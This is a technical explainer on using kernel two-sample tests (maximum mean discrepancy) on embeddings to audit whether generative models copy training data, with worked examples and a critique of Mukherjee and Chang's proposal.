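# Kernel two-sample tests on embeddings as an audit of whether a generative model copies its training data

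## What the audit asks and where the idea came from

A generative model is a program that learns from a large collection of existing works and produces new text, images or sound. Courts, artists and the companies that sell these models want to know how much of the output is new and how much is copied from those works. One way to investigate is with a statistical tool called the kernel two-sample test. An auditor collects a batch of the model's outputs and a batch of human works, then uses a trained encoder to turn each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar works. The auditor then measures how far apart the two batches are as groups, usually with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) offered this test as evidence on whether generative models are "mere regurgitators" of their training data. Anirban Mukherjee,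 a principal at a firm called Avyayam Holdings, and Hannah Chang, a marketing professor at Singapore Management University, wrote the paper for intellectual property lawyers.

### The terms, and two bakeries

A model's training corpus is the set of works it was trained on. The auditor collects an output sample from the model, under stated prompts and settings, and compares it with a reference sample of works. The reference sample may consist of training works or of held-out data, meaning works from the same source that the model never trained on. An auditor who cannot see the training corpus has to use other works in its place, called a proxy reference.

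A model has memorised a training work if it stores the work in a form from which someone could recover it. Reproduction, or regurgitation, occurs when an output copies a particular training work exactly or nearly. A model may have memorised a poem and never print it under the prompts an auditor tries. The copy rate, written ε, is the share of outputs that are reproductions. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) trained a small image generator on 200 photographs and drew 500 samples, of which 401 were near-duplicates of training pictures, a copy rate of 80%. When they trained the same design on 50,000 photographs, they checked 500 samples against 2,000 of the training pictures and found no copies.

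A comparison of two bakeries illustrates the statistical terms. A grocer buys loaves from Alder and Birch and wants to know whether both use the same recipe, so she weighs twenty loaves from each. Her null hypothesis, the assumption she tests, is that both sets of weights come from one distribution, meaning that light and heavy loaves are equally common at both bakeries. Birch's loaves turn out 30 grams heavier on average. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the null hypothesis were true. If chance alone would produce such a gap twice in a hundred tries, the p-value is 0.02. People often misread this as the probability that the recipes are the same. The grocer decided beforehand to reject the null hypothesis if the p-value was 0.05 or less, so she rejects it. That cut-off, called the level of the test, limits how often she will report a difference when none exists.

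She can also miss a real difference between the recipes. Power is the probability that the test rejects when the recipes differ, and it would be low with only three loaves from each shop, so she would learn almost nothing if the test failed to reject.

Any procedure of this kind is a two-sample test. The grocer's version compares only average weights, so it can't distinguish two bakeries whose loaves have the same average weight, even if one bakery's loaves vary far more. A kernel test compares whole distributions, even when each item takes hundreds of numbers to describe.

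### Three questions about copying

Now suppose the grocer hears a rumour that Birch does not bake and just resells Alder's bread. Her scales are little help in checking this, because the weights match whether Birch resells a fair selection of Alder's loaves or bakes its own from the same recipe. If Birch resells only Alder's biggest loaves, the weights differ and she rejects the null hypothesis, even though Alder baked every loaf on Birch's shelf.

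An auditor who wants to know whether a model copies can run into the same trouble, because the word covers at least three questions:

1. The distribution question: do the outputs and the reference works have the same distribution?
2. The held-out question: do the outputs lie closer to training works than to comparable held-out works?
3. The single-work question: does this output copy this work?

An MMD test between an output sample and a reference sample addresses the distribution question and neither of the others.

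Meehan and colleagues (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, considered the extreme case of a model whose outputs are random draws from its own training set. The MMD between those outputs and the training set is very near zero. The MMD between the training set and held-out human work is also very near zero, because both come from the same source, so the MMD can't distinguish pure copying from new work.

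*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012), the paper that gave the kernel test its standard form, describes a similar machine. It uses the example to show that no two-sample test can guarantee good power at a fixed sample size without assumptions about how the distributions differ. The example starts with a source of works and a stock of m² items drawn from it. A second source hands out only items from that stock, at random. Someone who takes m items from the second source will, more often than not, see no item twice, and in that case the m items have the same distribution as m fresh draws from the original source. With m = 50, the stock holds 2,500 works and the chance of getting 50 different ones is better than 60%. When that happens, no two-sample test that compares those 50 with fresh works can detect the copier, whatever the kernel. An auditor who had the 2,500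 works on file could still answer the single-work question by matching each of the 50 outputs to its original.

The held-out question uses a different comparison, checking whether outputs are closer to the training images than to other images drawn in the same way from the same source. Majhi and Bagchi give the reasoning behind it. A model that has memorised nothing may still favour the kind of image it trained on, but it cannot favour its particular training images over the held-out ones, because nothing in it distinguishes the two groups. In the bakery, the grocer would photograph crusts and check whether Birch's loaves resemble the ones Alder sent out by van this morning more than the ones that stayed on Alder's shelves. If they consistently do, that is hard to explain by a shared recipe. It still falls short of copying, since outputs can be closer to the training works as a group without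 any of them reproducing one.

A single image does not provide two groups to compare, so Majhi and Bagchi compare the suspect image with control images that the model has not memorised, each with its own generated outputs. They score every image and check whether the suspect image's score is unusual among the control scores.

### From a hypothesis test to a quality score

The kernel two-sample test is older than the generative models that auditors now want to use it on. Borgwardt and co-workers published a forerunner in 2006, several papers followed in 2007, and a 2012 article by Gretton and colleagues brought the work together. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is the largest gap that any smooth function can produce between its average on one sample and its average on the other. When the MMD is small, the samples look alike.

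Kernel two-sample tests were developed with laboratory and database problems in mind. When two laboratories measure gene activity in the same type of tissue, a biologist needs to know whether the data can be pooled or whether some difference in procedure shifted the results. For diagnosis, a researcher may want to know whether two subtypes of a cancer are statistically distinguishable. Someone merging two databases needs to know which columns hold the same kind of entry. In each case, the user wants to know whether two samples come from the same distribution.

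In 2015, two machine learning groups, led by Li and by Dziugaite, trained image generators to minimise the MMD between generated and real images. In 2017, Sutherland and colleagues trained a generator to minimise the power of an MMD test, so that the test would fail to distinguish its images from real ones. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) recounts this history. The paper studies generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to fool a second network that compares its output with real data.

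The same paper introduced the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which is the squared MMD between two sets of images after an image classifier named Inception has turned each image into numbers. KID was an alternative to the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a score from 2017 that summarises each set as a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution and compares the two distributions. FID estimates are too high on small samples. When Bińkowski and colleagues compared the training and test halves of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, KID settled at zero with only a small number of images, while FID was still about 8.1 with 10,000.

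For both scores, lower is better. On a collection of bedroom photographs, real held-out pictures got a KID of 0.000, the best GAN in the comparison got 0.028, and the worst got 0.370. The high score was a sign of bad pictures, not originality.

In *Rethinking FID* (2024), Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues replaced Inception with CLIP, an encoder trained on 400 million captioned images, and called the resulting score CMMD. They note that MMD was first used as part of a two-sample test but can also be used on its own as a distance. To test CMMD, they compared a full image generator with a deliberately weakened version. Human raters preferred the full model's image in 92.5% of pairs and the weakened model's in 6.9%. FID and KID both ranked the weakened model first, while CMMD ranked the full model first, with a distance of 0.721 against 0.951. Since KID and CMMD are both forms of MMD, KID's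 poor result is not evidence against MMD itself. Jayasumana and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the Inception embeddings.

Recent papers follow the same convention. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) presents the same estimator, under the name Kernel Audio Distance, as a way to evaluate generated music. In *M3-Score*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026) use MMD to grade synthetic CT and MRI scans. They add a p-value, which KID and CMMD do not supply by default, but still treat a small distance as a sign of a faithful generator. They measure memorisation with a separate score, based on the distance between each generated scan and its nearest real one.

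At least one group had already used the kernel test as an audit. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) applies it to companies that sell online access to a language model, where a customer cannot see which model produces the answers. The customer compares a sample of answers from the service with a sample from the model the company advertises. Both samples are model outputs, and the customer wants to detect a difference between their distributions.

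### Mukherjee and Chang reverse the reading

Mukherjee and Chang use the same distance but count a large value in the model's favour. They argue that existing scores have "an inverted objective" because engineers built them to measure fidelity to the data, while a court wants to know how distinct the output is from that data. They also object that a score alone has no scale, so nobody can say whether an FID gap of 10 is large.

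Mukherjee and Chang begin with how the law compares works. A patent examiner compares a claimed invention with particular earlier inventions. A copyright court compares two works and asks, among other things, whether an ordinary person would find them substantially similar. This is workable for a painter with a finite catalogue, but a generator can keep producing new pictures, so any handful of outputs may be close to the reference works or far from them by luck. They argue that averaging the pairwise similarities does not solve this problem, because the average comes with no null hypothesis and a court cannot tell whether it is surprising. The court cannot rely on visual inspection either, and they cite a finding that people tell AI-generated art from human art only about 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model's owner also often withholds the training corpus.

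So they propose to judge the process that produces the works instead of any single work. They treat an artist or a model as a probability distribution and the works as draws from it. A monkey at a typewriter might, given unlimited time, produce a Shakespeare sonnet, but no one would mistake its collected output for Shakespeare's.

The application to regurgitation first appeared in April 2025, in an earlier version of the paper titled *Charting the Parrot's Song*. The title alludes to the "stochastic parrot", a phrase from a 2021 critique by Bender and co-authors, which Mukherjee and Chang read as the view that language models only stitch together patterns from their training data. Mukherjee and Chang argue that a system's outputs, taken together, will look very similar to its training data if it merely replicates or closely imitates that data, and will differ significantly if they are new.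 The January 2026 version turns this into a formal test. The null hypothesis is that the model's outputs and a human reference class share one distribution, which is what they expect of a model that only resamples its training corpus. They take a rejection as evidence of what they call "interpolative distinctiveness", meaning that the model mostly works by filling in the space between the works it learned from.

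The prediction concerns the training corpus, but the reference sample in their study of art is a proxy, a curated set of human paintings, because they could not observe what the models had trained on. They also describe the test's significance level as the statistical counterpart of a legal standard of proof. That comparison could mislead, since a p-value of 0.01 does not mean there is a 99% probability that the model is distinct.

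Mukherjee and Chang base their case on two findings taken together. The AI pictures in their study were statistically distinct from human art in every style they tested, yet people struggle to tell such pictures apart from human art. They consider neither finding sufficient alone, because random noise would also be very far from human art without anyone calling its generator creative, and a good copier could also make work that is hard to tell from human work. Whether the combination excludes copying is a separate question.

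They are open about one thing the test will miss. They write the model's output distribution as a mixture,

Q = (1 − ε) Q_novel + ε P_training,

where Q_novel is the distribution of the new work, P_training that of the training corpus, and ε the copy rate. When ε is small, Q stays far from P_training and the MMD stays high, so the copies disappear into the average. Their own illustration is a model that is 99% creative and 1% regurgitative. The test will find it distinct, they write, "but copyright law still cares about that 1%." For a service that produces a million images, 1% is ten thousand copies.

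For this reason they ask for two inquiries side by side, an MMD test for the process and a nearest-neighbour audit for the items. In the nearest-neighbour audit, the auditor looks up the closest reference work to each output and inspects the suspicious pairs. They would let the two results lead to different remedies. They compare a model that is distinct overall but sometimes copies to a printing press that occasionally turns out a defective copy, and they suggest damages aimed at the infringing outputs. A model whose output could not be distinguished from its training corpus would compete with the original works as a whole, which they see as grounds for a broader injunction or for making the owner give up profits.

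## Turning texts and images into vectors

An auditor computes the MMD from vectors, so the test cannot detect any difference that the encoder discards. An encoder is a neural network trained for some other task, and that task determines which works get similar vectors. Two paintings of the same bridge at dusk may get nearly the same vector from one encoder and quite different vectors from another.

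For art, Mukherjee and Chang use a version of CLIP that turns each picture into a vector of 1,024 numbers. CLIP learns to place a picture's vector near that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. The vector therefore depends strongly on subject, style and general composition, and only slightly on the exact position of a brushstroke. Mukherjee and Chang want an off-the-shelf encoder because no court can train a new one for each dispute. They concede that CLIP learned mostly from Western internet pictures and may represent other traditions poorly, and they recommend checking any result with several encoders.

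For patent abstracts they use GIST-small, a sentence transformer that represents each text as 384 numbers and is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. They chose it over MiniLM, a common alternative, because it had a better signal-to-noise ratio in their own test. Choosing an encoder this way does little harm in a validation exercise, where everyone already knows that chemistry patents differ from electrical ones. But an auditor who tried five encoders on the disputed works and kept the one with the widest gap would no longer have a valid p-value.

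Text encoders also have a length limit. In *GIST-Embedding-v0*, avsolatorio's configuration file for a larger model of the same family sets the limit at 512 tokens, or word pieces. Another sentence encoder cuts text off after 256, according to documentation quoted by luciancap001 in a user post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*. A patent abstract usually fits within these limits, but two novels with the same first page could get the same vector, no matter how much the rest differs.

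Dropping information can be useful in an embedding. Mukherjee and Chang laid grid watermarks over human paintings and compared them with the clean versions. Even when the watermark was as strong as the picture, the test found no significant difference in any of three styles, with p-values from 0.31 to 0.72. They count this as robustness to damaged files, though it is partly because both samples contained the same paintings, which made them more alike. But in a copying dispute, a watermark may be the evidence. The English High Court made a limited finding of trademark infringement against Stability AI, Stable Diffusion's developer, because early versions of the model produced pictures with Getty Images' watermarks.

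### Two propositions about embeddings

Mukherjee and Chang prove two propositions to justify working with vectors. The first concerns injective encoders, which never give two different works the same vector, and characteristic kernels. A kernel is the function that scores the similarity of two vectors, and it is characteristic if the MMD is zero only when two distributions are identical. With such an encoder and kernel, the MMD is zero only when the works themselves have the same distribution, so in principle the test can detect any difference between the distributions.

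If two sources have different distributions of works, there must be some set of works, say pictures with a red sky, that one source produces more often than the other. The encoder never gives two works the same vector, so no other work shares a vector with a red-sky picture, and the same source also produces the red-sky vectors more often. The two distributions of vectors therefore differ, and a characteristic kernel gives them an MMD above zero.

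Whether real encoders are injective is less clear. Mukherjee and Chang argue that the risk of collisions is negligible, because a vector of 1,024 numbers can take more than 10^5000 values, far more than there are meaningfully different pictures. Injectivity does fail for texts longer than the encoder's length limit. For texts within the limit, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) offers some support from decoder-only language models, the type behind most chatbots. It proves that, with random starting weights and ordinary training, different prompts almost surely lead to different internal states at the last token. It also reports billions of comparisons on six models, with no collisions. The theorem does not cover CLIP or sentence transformers.

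Even where injectivity holds, it guarantees only that different inputs get different vectors, and those vectors can still be very close. Nikolaou and colleagues counted two vectors as a collision only if they were within 10^-6 of each other. The distances they measured were far larger, but a pair just over that threshold would still count as distinct, and a kernel would score the two vectors as practically identical.

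The proposition also concerns complete distributions, and an auditor has only samples. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, measured how much this matters. They took vectors of small photographs from the Inception classifier, split them into two samples, and rotated one sample about its centre. This kept the average and total spread the same but changed the directions in which the vectors varied. They then ran a permutation test with a Gaussian kernel, which is characteristic. The test detected the rotation in 3 of 20 runs with 780 photographs per sample, and in every run with 10,000. The first proposition is true at both sample sizes, so an auditor cannot use it to judge whether the samples are large enough to detect a difference.

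The second proposition deals with approximate encoders. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the first sample, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average across the two. Suppose a cheaper encoder changes every similarity score by at most e. Each within-sample average then moves by at most e. The cross-sample average also moves by at most e, but it counts twice. The total change is at most e + e + 2e, so

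|change in MMD²| ≤ 4e.

Mukherjee and Chang call this a "safety guarantee" and give an example in which similarities on a scale from 0 to 1 are off by at most 0.01, so the MMD² moves by at most 0.04. That is small compared with the MMD²'s possible range for such a kernel, 0 to 2, but large compared with their own results. They report an MMD² of 0.027 between Impressionism and Realism and, with one encoder, 0.047 between human art and Stable Diffusion's pictures. An error of 0.04 could account for all of the first value and most of the second.

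This is a worst case, and real errors often cancel. If every similarity rises by the same amount, the MMD² does not change. The error reaches 4e only when similarities within the samples shift one way and similarities across them shift the other way, as happens when a processing step makes items in the same sample more alike and items in different samples less alike. Mukherjee and Chang report no value of e for CLIP, so we cannot calculate the bound for their art study.

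They also derive a version for the Gaussian kernel. If squared distances are off by at most η, the MMD² changes by at most 2η/σ², where σ is the bandwidth, the distance over which the kernel counts two vectors as similar. This version assumes the same bandwidth for both encoders, but in their experiments they recompute it for each set of vectors, so the bound does not apply directly.

### Raw pixels and learned features

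Raw pixels satisfy the first proposition, because two different images always have different pixels. An auditor could do without an encoder if injectivity were what mattered in practice. Mukherjee and Chang ran the test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, representing each image first by its 784 pixel values and then by 84 numbers from a small network they had trained to recognise digits. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the test rejected at the 0.01 level.

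| Digits compared | Pixels, 6 a side | Network, 6 a side | Pixels, 10 a side | Network, 10 a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 and 5 | 22% | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| 4 and 9 | 8% | 99% | 37% | 100% |

With six images in each sample, the test rarely distinguishes 4s from 9s using raw pixels, which are an injective encoding, but almost always does using the network's embeddings, which discard most of the image. Pixel distances depend on slant, thickness and position, which vary widely even among 4s. The network learned to discard those differences and keep the shape.

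Mukherjee and Chang, however, trained the network on thousands of labelled digits to tell apart the same ten classes they later tested. CLIP had no comparable training in telling human paintings from a particular model's output. So the 99% is good evidence that a suitable encoder raises power, but it doesn't show how suitable CLIP is.

### The same paintings in three encoders

Mukherjee and Chang then kept the pictures fixed and compared three encoders: CLIP, DreamSim and the variational autoencoder (VAE) inside Stable Diffusion. DreamSim's developers trained it on synthetic images and tuned it to match people's judgements of similarity. The VAE compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, here 16,384 of them, from which a second network can rebuild the picture. Stable Diffusion generates pictures in this compressed form.

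Averaged over ten artistic styles, the MMD² between human art and Stable Diffusion's images was 0.235 with CLIP, 0.145 with DreamSim and 0.047 with the VAE. For Latent Diffusion, an older model, the values were 0.163, 0.107 and 0.018. Despite these differences, the test was significant at the 0.01 level in all 90 comparisons, which covered three encoders, three pairs of sources and ten styles.

They had predicted this order. A diffusion model's images must stay close to real pictures in the model's own VAE space to be coherent, so the gap should be smallest there. CLIP was trained on pictures that people made, so the gap should be largest in its embeddings. They conclude that AI art occupies regions of meaning where human art is rare.

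That reading may be right, but the three numbers are not on the same scale. The encoders were built for different purposes, their vectors differ in length, and the auditor resets the bandwidth to the typical distance in each space. An MMD² of 0.047 on vectors of 16,384 numbers therefore does not represent a difference one fifth as large as 0.235 on vectors of 1,024. Mukherjee and Chang want the size of the MMD to inform the legal remedy, but a party could shrink the reported value fivefold by choosing the VAE as the encoder.

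An auditor should expect a rejection for most generators, including ones that sometimes copy, because encoders of this kind pick up traces of how a work was made. In *Understanding Generative AI Content with Embedding Models*, Vargas, Cannon and colleagues (2024) trained simple linear classifiers on embeddings of human and AI work. The classifiers were right 99.0% of the time on forum answers and 99.3% on pictures of cats. One of the image generators had been trained on the same collection that supplied the real cat photographs, and a classifier still told its pictures from the real ones with 94.4% accuracy. These generators date from 2024 or earlier, but Mukherjee and Chang found no sign that the gap closes. Pictures from FLUX-Krea, a model from July 2025, also differed significantly from human art.

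### UMAP and two values for one comparison

Before computing the MMD in their main art analysis, Mukherjee and Chang use a method called UMAP to shorten the CLIP vectors from 1,024 numbers to 64, because very long vectors are sensitive to noise and leave the data sparse. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, then searches for an arrangement in fewer dimensions that keeps linked points together and unlinked points apart. It preserves neighbourhoods much better than it preserves distances, which is a drawback here because the MMD is calculated from distances.

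They fit UMAP on the pooled sample of human and AI works. Separate fits would give each group its own coordinates, so the two groups could land far apart even if they came from the same source. Pooling also keeps the permutation test valid, because the fit doesn't use the labels that the test later shuffles.

Mukherjee and Chang report reliable detection with six pictures from each source, using vectors reduced to 64 dimensions with UMAP. UMAP needs more points than target dimensions, so the reduction can't be fitted on those twelve pictures alone. They must have fitted it on a larger collection, and their appendix describes a stored file of 64-number vectors for the whole set of images. A litigant who had only six pictures from each source could not repeat the procedure.

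They did check how much UMAP changes the MMD², but on digits. Reducing the 84 numbers to 10 changed it by a little under 0.1 on average. That is modest for digit pairs, whose values lie between 0.81 and 1.22, but it would be a large error on a value of 0.235.

The art study contains a bigger discrepancy. In the main results, the average within-style MMD² between human art and Stable Diffusion is 0.837. In the comparison of encoders, what looks like the same quantity in CLIP is 0.235. The figure for Latent Diffusion drops from 0.775 to 0.163. Mukherjee and Chang do not explain the gap. They state that they applied UMAP for the main results but don't mention it for the comparison of encoders. Their software stores both the raw and the reduced CLIP vectors, and they don't say which they used in the second analysis.

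UMAP is a possible cause. One hint is that the 2026 paper's pooled values resemble those in its 2025 version, *Charting the Parrot's Song*, which used the same CLIP model without any reduction. With all styles pooled, the 2025 version reported 0.113 for Stable Diffusion and 0.081 for Latent Diffusion, and the 2026 paper reports 0.125 and 0.078. The 2026 paper's within-style average for Stable Diffusion is higher, at about 0.23.

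The reported MMD² values also fit a kernel computed on UMAP output. If UMAP turns the two samples into two tight clumps with a clear gap between them, similarity within each clump is close to 1. The bandwidth is the median distance over all pairs, and slightly more than half of the pairs cross the gap, so the bandwidth is about the width of the gap. The Gaussian similarity at that distance is exp(−1/2), or 0.61, so the MMD² is about 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.78. The reported values for the ten styles run from 0.788 to 0.876. Raw CLIP vectors would give a lower MMD², because two human paintings are already some distance apart, which lowers the similarity within their sample.

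Only a rerun with and without UMAP would settle the matter, since the two analyses may also differ in their samples or settings. If the clumps explain the score, 0.837 shows little more than that the two groups are separated, because moving the clumps twice as far apart would double the bandwidth and leave the MMD² unchanged. Mukherjee and Chang compare 0.837 with the 0.859 they find between Art Nouveau and Japanese Ukiyo-e prints, and conclude that AI art is about as far from human art as those traditions are from each other. But both pairs could score this high just because UMAP separated them.

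UMAP can also hide a difference. Vargas and colleagues embedded real scientific abstracts and abstracts written by a language model. The two groups overlapped almost entirely in a UMAP plot, but a linear classifier on the embeddings separated them with 99.8% accuracy.

### Copies, paraphrases and new works on the same subject

For a copying audit, the encoder should give a copied work a very different similarity score from an original work on the same subject. Semantic encoders instead aim to give works with similar meanings similar vectors. An exact copy of a text has a cosine similarity of 1 with its source, but an ordinary text search would also find it. Copies with a few words changed, paraphrases and independent accounts of the same event are harder to distinguish because they can all score high.

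*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) shows that many outputs can score high on similarity without being exact copies. The paper tests a way to stop a language model from reciting its training data by adjusting its internal activations. Before any adjustment, 53.5% of the outputs from Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, reproduced the training text exactly. Another 30.7% were not exact copies but had a MiniLM similarity above 0.8 to the training text. A weak adjustment made this second group larger. The paper warns that the score cannot by itself separate leaked content from legitimate similarity. It did not compare copies, paraphrases and independent texts, so it gives no error rate.

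For images, an auditor can use an encoder built to detect copies. Self-Supervised Copy Detection (SSCD) turns each image into a vector of 512 numbers and is trained to recognise an image after someone has altered it. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large collection of captioned images, used SSCD to remove duplicates. SSCD found flipped, cropped, recoloured or watermarked copies, which led to the removal of 5.22 million images beyond those a simpler fingerprint had caught. Different photographs of the same scene or the same kind of object got low similarity scores and stayed in, whereas CLIP is likely to place such photographs close together.

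SSCD is largely insensitive to text inside an image. *MONET* shows two quotation cards with the same portrait and different words that scored 0.91, so an auditor would have to inspect memes, posters and book covers by eye. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) reports that SSCD and DreamSim often found a plausible source for a generated image, but that the top candidates had similar scores, which made it hard to choose a cut-off. This criticism helps the paper argue for its own detector, which combines CLIP with two other kinds of features.

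Neither paper tests CLIP alone against SSCD on the same pictures, so the main argument for SSCD is that its makers trained it to detect copies. Researchers still differ in which encoder they use. *Safer Prompts* (2025) used CLIP to look for infringing images, but noted that some encoders respond more to objects and others to artistic style. Mukherjee and Chang used CLIP and two measures of visual similarity in their nearest-neighbour audit, and did not try a copy-detection encoder.

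SSCD is suited to a nearest-neighbour audit. Replacing CLIP with SSCD in the MMD test would not make the test detect copying, because a model that outputs randomly chosen training works matches the distribution of its corpus in every encoder.

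## The MMD statistic and what each kernel can see

Once every work is a vector, the auditor needs a single number for the gap between two sets of vectors. Gretton (2018), in the lecture slides *The Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, starts with an obvious first choice, the distance between their averages, and then turns to cases where it fails. Two bell curves with different centres have different averages, so comparing averages is enough. Two with the same centre but different widths have the same average, though the averages of their squares differ. A Gaussian curve and a Laplace curve, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, can have the same average and average square, and then only the averages of higher powers differ.

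Each quantity in this list (x, x², x⁴ and so on) is a feature of the item x. A kernel lets the auditor compare the averages of infinitely many features without computing them one by one.

### From features to three averages

Let φ(x) be the list of features of an item x. The kernel k(x, y) multiplies the lists for x and y entry by entry and adds up the products. If the features are x and x², for instance, then k(x, y) = xy + x²y². The Gaussian kernel,

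k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

corresponds to an infinitely long list, but it takes only the distance between x and y and the bandwidth σ to compute it. Its value is 1 when the two vectors coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

The average of φ(x) over a whole distribution is that distribution's mean embedding. The name is confusing, because an encoder's embedding describes one work and a mean embedding describes a whole distribution of works. The MMD is the straight-line distance between two mean embeddings. If a and b are the mean embeddings, then ‖a − b‖² = a·a + b·b − 2a·b, and each of these products is an average kernel score. With m items in sample X and n in sample Y, Gretton and colleagues estimate the squared MMD as

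MMD²ᵤ = 1/(m(m−1)) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n−1)) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(mn) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The first two sums run over pairs of different items within one sample, and the last runs over all pairs with one item from each sample. We exclude pairs of an item with itself because their Gaussian kernel value always equals 1, which would raise the estimate even for identical distributions. Excluding them makes the estimator unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated samples equals the true squared MMD.

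Four points are enough to work through it by hand. Take X = {0, 1}, Y = {3, 4} and σ = 1.

- Within X, the one pair is 1 apart and scores exp(−1/2) = 0.6065.
- Within Y, the one pair is also 1 apart and scores 0.6065.
- Across the samples, the distances are 3, 4, 2 and 3. The scores are 0.0111, 0.0003, 0.1353 and 0.0111, with an average of 0.0395.

The estimate is 0.6065 + 0.6065 − 2 × 0.0395 = 1.134, or about 1.13.

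An unbiased estimate of a squared distance can be negative, even though the distance itself can't. If the samples were {0, 4} and {1, 3}, each point's nearest neighbour would be in the other sample and the estimate would be −0.48. When two distributions are identical, the true value is 0, so an estimator that is right on average must sometimes give values below 0. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026), which uses KID to grade predicted microscope images, treats values near zero, positive or negative, as no detectable difference. Nishankar and colleagues replace negative values with 0, which they acknowledge adds a small upward bias.

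A kernel is characteristic if its feature list is rich enough that two different distributions always have different mean embeddings. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic, but a polynomial kernel is not, because its feature list is finite. For example, Gretton and colleagues point out that a degree-two polynomial kernel cannot separate distributions that have the same mean and variance but differ in kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are.

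### Bandwidth and the median heuristic

Even with four points, the estimate depends heavily on the bandwidth. At σ = 0.1, points one unit apart already score almost zero, so all three averages and the estimate are almost zero too. At σ = 100, every pair scores almost 1, so the averages nearly cancel and the estimate is 0.00085.

Gretton and colleagues avoid these extremes by setting σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. In the example, the six distances are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4, so the median is 2.5 and the estimate becomes 0.86. Mukherjee and Chang also use this rule, called the median heuristic. Gretton and colleagues offered it as a rule of thumb and left open how best to choose σ. The bandwidth that gives the largest estimate does not necessarily give the test the most power, because the random variation in the estimate also changes with σ.

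Some users combine several bandwidths instead of relying on one. Nishankar and colleagues average Gaussian kernels over a geometric sequence of bandwidths around the median, so that differences at several scales contribute. Bińkowski and colleagues trained generators with a rational quadratic kernel, which amounts to a weighted mixture of Gaussian kernels of every bandwidth.

### Wide Gaussian kernels mostly compare averages

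When σ is large compared with the distances in the data, the Gaussian kernel is close to 1 − ‖x − y‖²/2σ² + ‖x − y‖⁴/8σ⁴. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski put this approximation into the formula for the squared MMD. The 1s cancel. The average squared distance within a distribution is twice its total variance, and across two distributions it is the sum of their total variances plus the squared distance between their means. The variances therefore cancel as well, which leaves

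MMD² = ‖Δμ‖²/σ² + terms of order 1/σ⁴,

where Δμ is the difference between the two ordinary mean vectors. So a very wide Gaussian kernel goes back to comparing averages, even though it is characteristic. In the four-point example the means differ by 3, and 3²/100² = 0.0009, close to the estimate of 0.00085 at σ = 100.

The difference in means still dominates the statistic at the median bandwidth, even though that bandwidth is not wide in this strict sense. Across fifteen pairs of music collections, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski found that the statistic at the median bandwidth was always between 0.64 and 0.67 times ‖Δμ‖²/σ².

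Differences in spread come in one order later. For two Gaussian distributions with equal means, the leading term is

[(tr Σ_P − tr Σ_Q)² + 2‖Σ_P − Σ_Q‖²] / 4σ⁴.

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together, and its trace, tr Σ, is the total variance. The first part sums the changes in variance across all coordinates before squaring, so a slight shrinkage of every coordinate produces a large value. A change that leaves the total variance the same affects only the second part, which squares each entry separately. In a cloud with variance 1 in each of 100 independent directions, the squared entries of Σ add up to 100, while the square of the total variance is 10,000.

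### KID's cubic kernel stops at the third moment

KID uses the kernel (1 + x·y/d)³, where d is the number of coordinates. Bińkowski and colleagues chose it because it has no parameter to tune, and because they did not want to score generators with the same kind of kernel they had trained them on. Expanding the cube, as Radzikowski and Modrzejewski do, gives an identity that holds exactly:

MMD² = (3/d)‖Δμ‖² + (3/d²)‖ΔM₂‖² + (1/d³)‖ΔM₃‖².

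M₂ holds the averages of all products of two coordinates, and M₃ holds the averages of all products of three. Together with the means, they determine the variances, covariances and skewness, which are all that KID depends on. A Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with the same centre and variance also have the same M₃, because both are symmetric. The cubic kernel therefore gives them an MMD of exactly zero, and no number of samples would let the test distinguish them. For the same reason, *DynaCell* warns that predictions with a low KID may fail to cover the full range of real images.

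The identity also shows that KID contains covariance information, but its covariance term carries an extra factor of 1/d, which is 1/2,048 for Inception features. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski caution that the coefficients alone do not determine the test's power, which also depends on the size of the moments and on random variation, and so has to be measured in experiments.

### Known changes applied to real embeddings

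Radzikowski and Modrzejewski drew two separate samples of 780 embeddings from the same collection, altered one in a known way, and ran a permutation test at the 0.05 level. They usually repeated this 20 times per setting. The sample size matched the smallest genre in their notated music. They used five embedding spaces: one for folk tunes in musical notation, two for audio clips from eight genres (one per encoder), and two for collections of small photographs, both embedded with Inception.

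They made three main changes. A shift moved the whole sample in a random direction by a tenth of its radius, defined as the square root of its total variance. A contraction moved every point a tenth of the way towards the mean. The rotation already described left the mean and total variance unchanged. To compare the changes fairly, they measured how far points must move to turn one distribution into the other, and made the rotation at least as large as the shift by that measure.

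Both default kernels, the median-bandwidth Gaussian and the cubic, detected the shift in every run in all five spaces. The Gaussian kernel detected the rotation in at most 4 of 20 runs and the cubic kernel in at most 3. The Gaussian kernel detected the contraction in every run, as the formula with the total variance would suggest, but the cubic kernel detected it in at most 6 of 20.

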